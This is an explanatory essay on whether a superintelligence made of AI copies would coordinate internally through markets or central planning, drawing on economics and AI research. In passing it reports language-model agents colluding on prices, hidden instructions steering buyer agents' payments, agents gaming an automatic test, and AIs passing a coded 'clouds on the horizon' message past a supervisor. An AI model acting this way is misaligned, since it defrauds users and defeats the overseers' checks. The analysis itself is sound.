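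Language models can collude on prices without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. The agents could see past prices but did not talk to each other. They avoided cuts that might start a price war and settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. The experiment involved sellers in a product market, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that bid for tasks.

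Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, tested AI agents as both buyers and sellers. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, compared offers from the businesses' agents and paid for one. The leading models came close to the best possible outcomes for customers when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying faster gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Businesses in such a market would have more reason to invest in speed than in quality.

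The Microsoft researchers also let some businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding instructions in their messages. Hidden instructions led some models to send all their payments to the cheating business, but none of the attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4. Miller and Drexler's protections would not have helped, because the customers' agents had the right to spend the money and were tricked into spending it badly. In the 1988 papers, Miller and Drexler considered this kind of fraud harder to prevent than theft.

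### How agent systems divide work in practice

Most large agent systems whose designs companies have published use orchestrators. According to Fradkin and Krishnan, commercial coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rely on central software that assigns subtasks, manages tools and decides when to retry.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question into parts, starts a sub-agent for each part and combines what they find. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers fixed this by adding rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. These rules work like a scheduler's quotas, since they depend on the type of question and not on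 what the answer is worth to the person asking. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the engineers recommended it only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost.

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported on its attempts to run many coding agents for long periods. At first the agents had equal status and chose tasks from a shared file, which they locked while choosing. Some held their locks too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then used planning agents to create tasks and worker agents to complete them, which worked much better. Neither system tested a market, because the agents had no prices. With prices, the reward for an unpopular task could have risen until some agent took it.

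Agent systems generally pay model companies by the token. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering half-price processing for requests that could wait up to a day. An orchestrator can use these prices to decide which model should do a job and when, even if no agent has its own budget.

When Fradkin and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 more time and OpenAI's Codex tools, it fixed 35 of the 50 bugs and used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the market that fixed 29. They argue that differences this large make it important to reserve the setup that uses more tokens for tasks that need it. They expect the best systems to combine bids with central records of each bidder's reliability, much as advertising auctions weight bids by the advertisement's relevance.

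## Whether a superintelligence would use markets inside itself

At Anthropic and Cursor, some agents assign work to others by instruction, without prices, and all the agents serve the same customer. A superintelligence might be in the same position on a far larger scale. *AGIs as collectives* argues that even if developers train only one artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do roughly whatever a person can), they will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. The copies would then have to divide processors, memory and work among themselves, as the objects in the 1988 papers did.

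The argument that they would do this without markets has four premises:

1. Markets do two jobs. They get parties with different goals to cooperate, and they gather scattered information about what resources are worth.

2. Copies of one program share a goal, so nobody has to pay them to cooperate.

3. A superintelligence can collect the scattered information itself and work out the best use of every resource.

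4. Trading has costs, so a system that needs neither job done is better off without it.

Few people dispute that markets do these two jobs or that trading uses resources. They disagree about whether copies would keep one goal and whether a centre could handle all the information. Miller and Drexler thought that information mattered more than incentives for software. In *Markets and Computation* they quote Hayek's remark that prices mainly guide people in what to do, and they add that the aim is not to make software work harder. On this view, the main reason for prices would remain even if there were no conflicts of interest.

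### Why firms exist

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. Inside a firm, a manager can move an employee to another department without any price changing. Coase's answer was that using a market has costs, which economists call transaction costs. Miller and Drexler list advertising, negotiation, accounting and establishing trust among them. A firm avoids many of these costs, but managing it becomes harder as it grows. In Coase's theory, a firm expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

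Most work happens inside firms, even in market economies. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines whether it was approaching the United States or the Soviet Union.

Miller and Drexler applied Coase's reasoning to programs of different sizes. Suppose keeping accounts for a job costs 1 and leads to choices that save 5% of the job's cost, while a full negotiation costs 20 and saves 10%. The table shows the net gain.

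| Cost of the job | Accounts only | Full negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | −19 |
| 100 | 4 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 80 |

The smallest job should run on simple instructions. The middle one should have a price, so that whoever plans the work can see what it costs, but only the largest is worth negotiating over. For this reason, Miller and Drexler expected small objects to group into "firms", with central direction inside each firm and trade between them. They expected competition to determine how large the firms become.

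AI could make the islands larger or smaller. Copies that understand each other perfectly would lower the cost of giving instructions, while agents that can negotiate a contract in a second would lower the cost of trade. In Coase's theory, the size of the islands depends on the balance between these costs, but the theory does not predict which will fall faster.

### Copies that share a goal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, expects the cost of giving instructions to fall much further. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) notes that many industries favour large companies, which can spread fixed costs over more sales, but that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. Dai attributes many of these costs to differences in what people want, which lead employees to hide information, managers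 to spend time checking on them, and each side to try to impress the other. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, almost all of these costs would disappear. Judging by efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

One gain Dai mentions comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one company makes engines at a cost of 2 each, another builds them into pumps, and neither has a competitor. At a price of *p*, customers buy 10 − *p* pumps, and the pump maker's only cost is the engine. The engine maker earns most by charging 6, and the pump maker then earns most by charging 8. They sell 2 pumps, and the engine maker earns 8 and the pump maker 4, for a total of 12. A single owner would pass engines to its pump department at their cost of 2, sell 4 pumps at 6 each, and earn 16, while customers would pay less.

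The merged company still uses a price, but neither department keeps a margin. The merger helps only because both companies had monopolies. If competition had already brought the price of an engine down to about 2, merging would achieve nothing.

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes such a company in more detail. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies review code, answer customers and handle negotiations, and the central model absorbs what they learn. Patel thinks such a company would not have a principal-agent problem, which is what economists call it when an employee pursues something other than the employer's interests. He gives his picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

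Carl Shulman had reached a similar conclusion about emulations, which are software models of particular human brains and would start out with human self-interest. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group could save an emulation's state when it is rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Self-interested emulations would prefer to escape deletion. Shulman thought this practice might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

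Shulman also explained how such groups would spread by competing in a market, even though they do not need one internally. Owners of emulations would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. A group with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for that hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains with little overhead. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from unrelated emulations, so applying the same rules among relatives would add little overhead. Hanson also pointed out that shared values do not guarantee coordination, since two drivers who both want to avoid a crash can still swerve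 the same way.

Hanson's comparison depends on how much effort it takes to make values the same. Copying a program takes almost none, so a group of AI copies would start with identical values, and most of the effort would go into keeping them that way.

### Whether copies keep the same goal

Identical programs can have conflicting goals if each goal refers to the copy that holds it. Suppose copy A has to finish a drug search, copy B has to design a chip, and both want the same 100 GPUs tonight. If each wants its own project to succeed, each has a reason to exaggerate its need, just as Alice and Bob had a reason to ask for the maximum weight.

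If both instead want the best total result, each can honestly report what the GPUs would be worth to its project. If A reports 40 and B reports 70, B gets the GPUs and nobody pays. Their estimates may still be wrong, since language models misjudge their own chances of success. But a centre that keeps records can correct for a known bias, more easily if the copies aren't trying to defeat the correction.

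Experience can also change a copy. Hanson thought that emulations assigned to different tasks would adapt to them, and that it might be impossible to merge the specialists back into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist. Shulman proposed replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state, before its values could drift.

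When the centre replaces a copy, it loses what that copy learned. If a copy needs 2 hours to learn the background to a task and is deleted after 3, it does useful work for only a third of its life. Shulman suggested saving a copy's state after it has learned the background, so that many new copies could start from there. A thousand copies could then share the same 2 hours of learning. But the saved state has had experiences that the original had not, so the centre has to test its loyalties again. The more specialised the work, the more saved states the centre has to test.

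Hanson doubted that values can be shared on a very large scale. Families, teams and firms share values more than nations do, and values may not be a small part of a mind that can be separated from the rest. This is reasonable evidence about people and animals, but they can't return to a saved state or let a colleague inspect their memory, as software can. The evidence from current AI is also indirect. The agents in Qi and colleagues' economy differed only in their prompts, yet some grew rich and others went bankrupt. This shows that copies can behave very differently, but not that their underlying goals differed.

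Drift would not necessarily be a reason to use a market, since the centre could also test, reset or replace copies. A market in which copies keep their earnings might speed up the drift, because copies that kept more for themselves would have more to spend on growing. Miller and Drexler expected this tendency towards profit-seeking in their own system.

Eric Drexler later questioned whether there would be a single goal to preserve. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, each with a limited task, that together could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. If different companies owned the services, they would have different interests and would have to trade. Each company could assign work among its own services as it liked, so on Drexler's account markets are likely between owners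 but may or may not be used within a company.

### The calculation debate

Even if all the parts of a system share the same goal, the system still has to work out what each resource is worth. In the socialist calculation debate, economists argued for decades about whether a planner could do this for a whole country. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, summarise the main positions and ask how AI changes them.

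Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planning was impossible without private ownership of the means of production. Machines and land have no genuine prices if nobody can own and trade them, so a planner can't tell whether a railway tunnel that needs more steel is cheaper than a longer route that needs more labour.

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, managers of state firms would treat the board's prices as given, and the board would adjust them according to excess demand, as on the network link. This scheme needs prices but no private owners. Hayek objected that the knowledge the board needed was scattered among millions of people. Lange later wrote that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

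Copies that share a goal would have no reason to lie to a central planner, which would remove one of central planning's worst problems. Factory managers had good reasons to mislead planners about their capacity, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that there is no good mathematical way of dealing with such lies.

Network links and mixture-of-experts models already work much as Lange proposed, with prices that no owner collects. They are evidence against Mises's claim, at least inside computers. But in both cases people had already written down what the system should achieve, such as an equal load for each expert.

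Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It turns knowledge that only a person on the spot used to have into data that anyone can copy, and it lets the centre process much more data. They point out that some companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, for example, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. These decisions were far simpler than those a superintelligence would face, but Hayek thought a distant office would make this kind of local decision badly.

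Their model compares a headquarters that owns everything with a system in which *N* local managers each own the assets they use. Central ownership produces more value if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *λ* is how much coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, *K* is the number of managers' assets that the headquarters can process, and *α* is the fraction of that return a manager could earn alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the centre may also do better when the condition does not hold.

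Suppose there are 100 managers, the headquarters can process the assets of 50, and *α* is 0.2. Coordination then has to multiply returns by more than 2.41. If AI lets the headquarters process all 100, the threshold falls to 1.20. But if the number of managers also doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 2.40. The threshold depends on the ratio *N*/*K*, so better processing helps the centre only if it grows faster than the number of things to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the machines themselves would create more situations that need planning.

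The model also assumes that managers have their own interests. They work harder when they own assets because ownership gives them something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail. Copies with a shared goal would not need this incentive, so ownership would matter much less for them than it does in the model. They would only have to choose where to make each decision.

### What it would cost to plan an economy

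Shalizi estimated how much computing a full plan would need, assuming the simplest useful kind of problem, linear programming. In linear programming, the planner maximises a weighted sum of outputs, and output is proportional to input. With the best general methods he knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose.

In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi wrote that good software could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different quantities. With 1,000 places, there are 1,000 times as many quantities, and the work rises by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. Computing one plan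 would take roughly a thousand years.

The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, because both computers and software had improved. A sufficiently fast computer could therefore plan the Soviet economy of 1983.

But an economy of AI agents would grow along with its computers, because the same hardware would run the agents and do the planning. Suppose the number of quantities to plan grows tenfold each time the hardware becomes ten times as powerful. The planning work then grows by a factor of 10^3.5 and the speed by a factor of 10, so a plan takes about 316 times as long.

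| Growth in both hardware and quantities | Time for one plan |
|---|---|
| None | 1 second |
| 10 times | 5 minutes |
| 100 times | 28 hours |
| 1,000 times | 1 year |

More computing power does not solve the problem if the economy grows at the same rate. But the calculation is for a planner that solves everything at once with a general method, and a real planner could use the problem's structure. For example, most products use only a few others as inputs, so software can skip the combinations that never occur.

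The planner could also divide a problem a thousand times as large into 1,000 separate parts and give each to its own machine. The plan would again take one second, but each machine would plan without accounting for the others, so two of them might plan to use the same steel. Shalizi observes that each machine would be very much like a firm, with a size that depends on how much information it can process.

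Prices can reduce these conflicts. In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in which a master program sends prices for the shared resources to smaller programs, which each return the best plan for their own part at those prices. The master program combines the plans, revises the prices and repeats. The programs use the prices only for calculation and don't earn or spend anything. Such methods make large problems more manageable, but Shalizi's estimate still generally applies, since calculating the best prices is as hard as calculating the best plan.

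Markets also require this work, but they spread it among the traders. Shalizi cites a result by Robert Axtell that traders who exchange goods in pairs can get close to market-clearing prices in a time that grows only as *n*². If *n* increases a thousandfold, the work grows by a factor of a million instead of 30 billion. But the outcome depends on who trades with whom and in what order, so it may differ from the planner's choice.

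Fixed costs make the problem harder for both. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a certain amount of fuel even if the plane is nearly empty. Similarly, loading a large AI model onto a machine takes the same amount of work whether the model then answers one question or a thousand. With fixed costs, no general method finds the best plan quickly, and the theorems showing that markets find the best allocation no longer hold.

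A planner also needs something to maximise. Shalizi thinks nations have no good way to weight millions of goods against each other, because people want different things and nobody has an opinion on most of the goods. Firms can plan because profit gives them a clear, if narrow, target. A superintelligence with one definite goal would resemble a firm in this respect, even if it controlled as many resources as a nation. It would still have to work out how much an hour of debugging or a better battery contributes to that goal.

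### A planner 100 milliseconds away

Distance limits a central planner however fast it thinks. Suppose a planner is 100 milliseconds away from a processor that chooses a new job every 10 milliseconds. A report on the processor's jobs takes 100 milliseconds to reach the planner, and even if the planner answers instantly, its order takes another 100 milliseconds to return. By then the processor has made twenty decisions. If jobs last 50 milliseconds on average and end at random, fewer than 2% of those in the report are still running.

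A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth through 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre. This delay matters more as processors get faster. If a processor chose a job every millisecond, an order from a scheduler on the other side of the Earth would arrive 200 decisions late, counting the time to send the request and receive the reply. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples at other scales, from signals crossing a single chip to spacecraft on Mars, which have to act on their own because messages from Earth take minutes to arrive.

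The planner can deal with the delay by sending instructions that stay useful longer. Once a minute, for example, it could tell the processor to run whichever job has the highest value after subtracting 0.5 for each gigabyte of memory the job needs. The processor would make 6,000 decisions before the next message. The 0.5 is a shadow price, and the processor uses it without a budget, a bid or an owner.

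The processor therefore has to decide on the spot, as Hayek argued, but it doesn't have to own anything. Prices based on late information can also become unstable, as on the network link, so a distant planner would have to change them slowly and leave surprises to local rules.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that no set of instructions covers every situation, so distant agents may need "residual rights of control", the right to decide whatever the instructions leave open. Such rights are easier to grant than ownership. For example, a ship's captain can change course in a storm without owning the ship or keeping the profits of the voyage.

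### Checking the planner's own measures

A planner with perfect information can still pursue the wrong target. A software company might reward its teams for daily users and discover too late that the users never pay. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes companies as having two levels of learning. Internally, they use fast methods, such as planning software and performance targets, that may be misguided. Profit and bankruptcy, which nobody can fake for long, slowly correct these methods from outside.

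The outer level is slow because it gives little information. If a company makes a billion decisions and then goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy gives almost no information about which decisions were wrong. This is the credit assignment problem that Baum's agents solved by paying each other. Branwen therefore thinks most of the learning has to happen inside, with the outer level as a check.

Branwen's example from AI is a 2018 experiment by Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned quickly from rewards for events within a match, such as picking up a flag. But an agent could collect many of these rewards and still hurt its team's chances of winning, so a second process compared the agents by how often they won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. It also adjusted how much each agent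 valued the different events. The researchers ran this outer check as a program, and the agents did not own or trade anything.

A superintelligence could similarly give several departments the same kind of work and shift computing power to those with the best results. Patel suggests something like this for automated companies. Branwen notes that large technology companies plan internally on a huge scale and show little sign of moving towards internal markets, although they sometimes use market-like methods to allocate resources.

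It is less clear where the outer check would come from if one system ran the whole economy. Patel says a company that grows too large risks letting its internal aims drift from market realities. A single system like this would have no outside customers and so no profits to measure, and Shalizi points out that it makes no sense for an economy to maximise its claims on itself. Collapsed bridges and failed experiments would still show what doesn't work, but not whether something that works was worth making.

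Trade among identical copies would not provide this check either. If the original overestimates the value of a project, its copies will probably do the same and bid up the price. The check requires either traders who differ or some contact with the outside world.

### When each arrangement would make sense

For its smallest and most frequent decisions, a superintelligence would probably use a scheduler that assigns resources directly. Keeping accounts for a job that costs 10 wasted money in the negotiation example, and an auction would take too long for a processor that makes a choice every few milliseconds. Fixed rules also work well when the jobs are similar or nothing is scarce.

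Computed shadow prices would suit larger decisions among copies that report honestly. In the network link example, giving the three users equal shares produces a total value of 6.02, while a price of 0.5 produces 6.24, the highest possible. The total is the same whether or not anyone collects the 0.5. An owner who did collect it might reduce that total, because these users spend 5 altogether at any price from 0.5 upwards, so an owner with running costs would earn more by selling less capacity at a higher price.

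Budgets become useful when the centre can't trust the copies' reports, either because their goals have drifted or because they misjudge their own work. With a budget, a department that exaggerates the value of one experiment has less to spend on the others. The centre can compare results afterwards and adjust the next budget, as in the two levels of learning that Branwen describes. But the centre would still have to decide how much each department should get.

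Letting programs own resources and keep their earnings makes sense when the parties have different goals. A superintelligence would have an obvious reason to trade this way with people, companies and other AIs that it does not control, but the case for doing so internally is much weaker. Hanson's argument that property rights are easy to extend applies best to copies of people, who would start with interests of their own. For copies with a shared goal, computed prices would probably provide most of the benefit, because the prices carry the information and ownership mainly adds an incentive that such copies don't need. This conclusion would change if copies drifted apart faster than the superintelligence could test or replace them, and nobody has yet measured how fast that would happen.

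## What control the centre gives up

With computed prices, a superintelligence could change any assignment at the next recalculation, but if programs owned their resources, they could refuse the change. The table compares the four arrangements from the auction among A, B and C.

| Arrangement | What the centre sets | What it can see | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Who gets each resource, and when | Every assignment, but little about what the work is worth | Any assignment, usually at the next time slice |
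| Computed shadow prices | The goal, the prices and the assignments | Reported values and all assignments | Any price or assignment, at the next recalculation |
| Granted budgets | Budgets, the money supply, reserve prices and rules | Bids, prices and spending | The next budget, but not what a program has already used |
| Ownership | The rules of trade and who owns what at the start | Prices, and payments if the accounts are open | Only what the rules let it take back |

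### Steering without assigning

Under granted budgets, the centre can issue money, divide it into budgets, tax it, set reserve prices and write the rules. If everyone receives new money in proportion to what they already have, it only raises prices, as with incomes in Spawn. It changes what programs can buy when some receive proportionally more than others. If a program holds 50 of the 100 units in circulation and the centre gives 100 new units to the rest, the program still has its 50 units, but its share falls to 25%. Any machines or memory it owns keep their value.

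The centre can no longer assign work directly. If it wants a drug search to run tonight, it has to outbid everyone else, or raise the search program's budget and hope the program spends the money on running tonight.

The centre is also less able to predict what will happen. *Markets and Computation* expects markets to produce order "beyond the ability of any individual to plan, implement, or understand", and counts this as an advantage. That is true if the centre cares only about the value of the results, but it is a drawback if the centre needs to know which projects will exist in a year.

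Encapsulation protects programs from each other, but it also hides their internal workings from the centre unless the rules make an exception.

### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose an agent starts with 1% of all the money in a system, and all agents reinvest what they earn. In each round, the agent's money grows by a factor 1.05 times as large as everyone else's. The ratio of its money to everyone else's starts at 1/99, and after *t* rounds it is

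1.05^*t* / 99.

The agent holds more than half of the money once this ratio passes 1, which happens when *t* exceeds log 99 / log 1.05 = 4.595 / 0.0488, or about 94.2. It therefore has a majority after 95 rounds.

| Rounds | Agent's share of all money |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 10.4% |
| 75 | 28.2% |
| 95 | 51.0% |
| 125 | 81.8% |
| 150 | 93.8% |

After 47 rounds, about halfway to its majority, the agent still has only 9%, so a centre that watches for large holdings will notice late. The starting share matters less than the growth rate. An agent that starts with 0.1% needs 142 rounds to reach a majority, while one that starts with 1% but grows only 1% faster needs 462. The 95 rounds in the first case take about three months if a round lasts a day, and just over an hour and a half if it lasts a minute.

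An agent's real advantage would usually shrink as it ran out of profitable jobs, its own purchases raised the prices it pays, and rivals copied its methods. Competition of this kind kept profits down in Baum's Hayek machine. But encapsulation lets an agent hide a good method from rivals so that they can't copy it.

Budgets granted by the centre don't compound by themselves, because the money programs spend goes back to the centre. They start to compound if the centre bases each budget on the last round's earnings, as it probably would if it wanted to reward good work.

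### What earns is not always what the centre wants

Thomas Malone, whose Enterprise system assigned tasks by bidding without money, thought markets would work better among programs than among people. Human traders need costly contracts to protect themselves from opportunists, but programmers could simply write programs that aren't opportunistic. Miller and Drexler replied that this works only within something like a single firm. In an open system, people with opposing interests write the programs, and systems like Eurisko may also evolve software "subject only to the constraint of market success".

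A superintelligence's copies would begin as a single firm in this sense, but selection could change them. Suppose the centre pays for software repairs that pass an automatic test. An honest agent repairs the fault at a cost of 8. A careless agent writes code that passes the test without repairing anything, at a cost of 5. If they bid against each other, the careless agent can charge less than 8 and still make a profit, which drives the honest agent out of business. Neither has to intend any deception. A scheduler that relied on the same test would accept bad repairs too, but it wouldn't give the careless agent a growing share of the system's money.

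Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on AI and cooperation, describes a deeper kind of drift, in which means turn into ends. Evolution favoured parents who looked after their children because this spread their genes, yet parents care about the children themselves. The chapter predicts a similar change in AI systems as markets divide work into ever narrower specialities. This prediction rests on an analogy rather than measurements. It applies mainly to programs that keep their memories and earnings for a long time, and much less to copies that the centre regularly replaces from a saved state.

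### Market power and hidden agreements

When a few agents own most of a resource, they can earn more by selling less of it. Suppose a system has 8 units of memory, and buyers request 10 − *p* units at a price of *p*. The market-clearing price is 2. The table shows what happens if each owner chooses how much to sell, given what the others are selling.

| Owners | Units sold | Price | Owners' total income | Value lost |
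|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal owners | 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Two equal owners | 6.67 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| One owner | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10.5 |

Ten owners could reach the same result as the single owner by agreeing to hold memory back. The centre would lose value, and also information about whether to build more memory. At a price of 5, it might conclude that one more unit would be worth 5 and build more, although three units are standing empty.

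Fish and colleagues found in pricing experiments that language models can settle on high prices without any agreement. The models can also agree in ways that a supervisor may miss. *Welcome New Players* describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had to give investment advice without revealing bad inside news about Microsoft, though it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Another AI worked out what this meant and changed its recommendation.

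The chapter also reports research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents able to read each other's source code might cooperate where theory normally predicts they would not. This would help honest traders keep their promises, but it would also help cartels. Cartels often break up because each member is tempted to undercut the rest in secret, and members that could inspect each other's code would have less reason to fear this.

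### Why a market need not act as one agent

The centre may be unable to steer the market by adjusting the market's overall goal, because there may not be one. Economists describe a consistent agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and the agent always picks the highest-scoring outcome available. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a market generally has no such function, because its choices depend on who holds the money.

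Suppose program A spends all its money on memory and program B spends all its money on processor time. Each resource costs 1 per unit, and the two programs have 100 between them. If A has 80, they buy 80 units of memory and 20 of processor time. If B has 80, they buy 20 and 80. A single buyer with fixed preferences would have bought the same mixture both times, because the prices and the total budget are the same. The market's purchases therefore also depend on a hidden state, which is how past trades have split the money between A and B. The traders won't undo that split, because the richer one would have to give money away.

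In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved more broadly that even if every trader has orderly preferences, the market's total excess demand can respond to prices in almost any way. The only restrictions are that it changes smoothly with prices, doesn't depend on the unit of currency, and keeps the value of what traders want to buy equal to the value of what they want to sell.

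A centre that raises the price of memory to reduce its use can make some programs use more, because the higher price makes programs that own memory richer. Suppose a program owns 10 units of memory and always uses equal amounts of memory and processor time, and processor time costs 1. If memory costs *p*, the program's memory is worth 10*p*, so it can afford 10*p*/(1 + *p*) units of each. It keeps 5 units of memory at a price of 1 and 8 at a price of 4. With enough such programs, a market may have several market-clearing prices, and a small tax may push it from one to another.

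The theorem shows what could happen with an unlucky mixture of preferences and property, but not how common such mixtures are. If all programs divided their spending in the same proportions, however rich they were, moving money between them wouldn't affect total demand, and the market would behave like a single buyer. Copies of one program might come close to this while they did similar work, but would not once they had specialised.

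Wentworth later changed his mind about part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) shows how traders who can sign contracts may merge into something like a single agent. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

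Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both can gain from a contract. John promises that he will sometimes accept a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises that he will sometimes accept a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, so they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Once both promises are binding, the pair has a complete ranking of the toppings and acts as a single agent would.

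The essay presents this as a sketch and assumes, for example, that John and David agree about which offers they are likely to receive. If the sketch is broadly right, Miller and Drexler's remark that such systems typically have no goals holds best where contracts are expensive, and much of Miller's later work was meant to make contracts cheap and secure. The agent that emerged would have the traders' goals, weighted towards those of the strongest bargainers, and could become a rival to the centre.

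### Remedies and their costs

Taxes can stop an agent's wealth from compounding, but a flat tax on all balances leaves every agent's share unchanged unless the centre pays out the proceeds in different proportions. Suppose 100 agents start with equal balances and one grows 5% faster than the rest. If the centre taxes all balances at the same rate after every round and divides the proceeds equally, the faster agent's share levels off instead of approaching 100%.

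| Tax per round | Share at which the fast-growing agent settles | Savings left after 20 rounds, before payouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 79% | 82% |
| 3% | 39% | 54% |
| 5% | 8% | 36% |
| 10% | 2% | 12% |

A tax high enough to restrain a fast-growing agent makes it very hard for anyone to save for a large project. Mirage's users faced a similar tax of 5% every four hours. If the agent is growing faster because it does better work, the tax also moves money from the best user of resources to the others.

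Money that expires prevents hoarding more thoroughly, but it distorts prices just before the deadline. Suppose three programs each have 30 units left on the last afternoon, and one more slice of processor time is worth 5 to each of them. They all bid 30 because they would lose the money anyway, so the price reflects how much money they had left rather than the value of the slice.

A cap on holdings limits each agent to a fixed share of all money, such as 10%. An agent at the cap gains nothing from further work, so the cap discourages the most successful agents first. They could also evade the cap by creating nominally separate agents to hold the surplus, and a centre that can't look inside agents may never discover the connection.

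Granting budgets avoids these problems by putting the centre back in control of the money, but the centre still has to decide how much each program deserves. Programs can then get larger budgets by making their results look good. *More on Selective Intervention*, a blog post on the economist Oliver Williamson, lists similar problems in companies: selective reporting, manipulated performance measures and managers who try to maximise their budgets. Williamson argued that a firm cannot step in only where a market fails and keep the market's incentives everywhere else.

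Programs would anticipate the centre's intervention. Suppose an agent can spend 10 on a better method that will earn 15. If it sees a 40% chance that the centre will confiscate the proceeds, it expects to earn only 9, so it doesn't invest. The centre loses the better method even if it never confiscates anything. The risk of confiscation matters less for copies that share the centre's goal, since they would invest for the sake of the result.

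Audits keep the market's incentives but require either frequent, expensive checks or large fines. The careless repairer saves 3 on each job, so if the centre thoroughly checks one job in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 to make cheating unprofitable. An agent with less than 30 couldn't pay it, so the centre would have to demand a deposit, which would keep out poor newcomers. If a check costs 8, as much as an honest repair, checking one job in ten adds 0.8 to the average cost of a job.

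Audits also conflict with encapsulation. *Welcome New Players* suggests letting evaluators test an AI model without seeing how it works, so that only the test results leave the owner's machine. At present this would cost too much to use widely, and a test of outputs could still miss a coded message that appears to be about something harmless, such as clouds.

### Hierarchies lose control too

A centre that gives orders doesn't get exactly what it wants either. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, explain how the loss accumulates. If a boss correctly receives 90% of the instructions from above and correctly passes on 95% of those, 0.90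 × 0.95 = 85.5% reach the worker correctly.

If the fraction of control kept at every step is *a* and there are *n* levels, total control is *a*^(*n* − 1). An organisation with a million workers has seven levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has a hundred.

| Control at each step | Ten subordinates each | A hundred subordinates each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 73% |
| 95% | 74% | 86% |
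| 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Fewer levels do better in the table, but a manager with a hundred subordinates has less time for each, so control at each step is lower.

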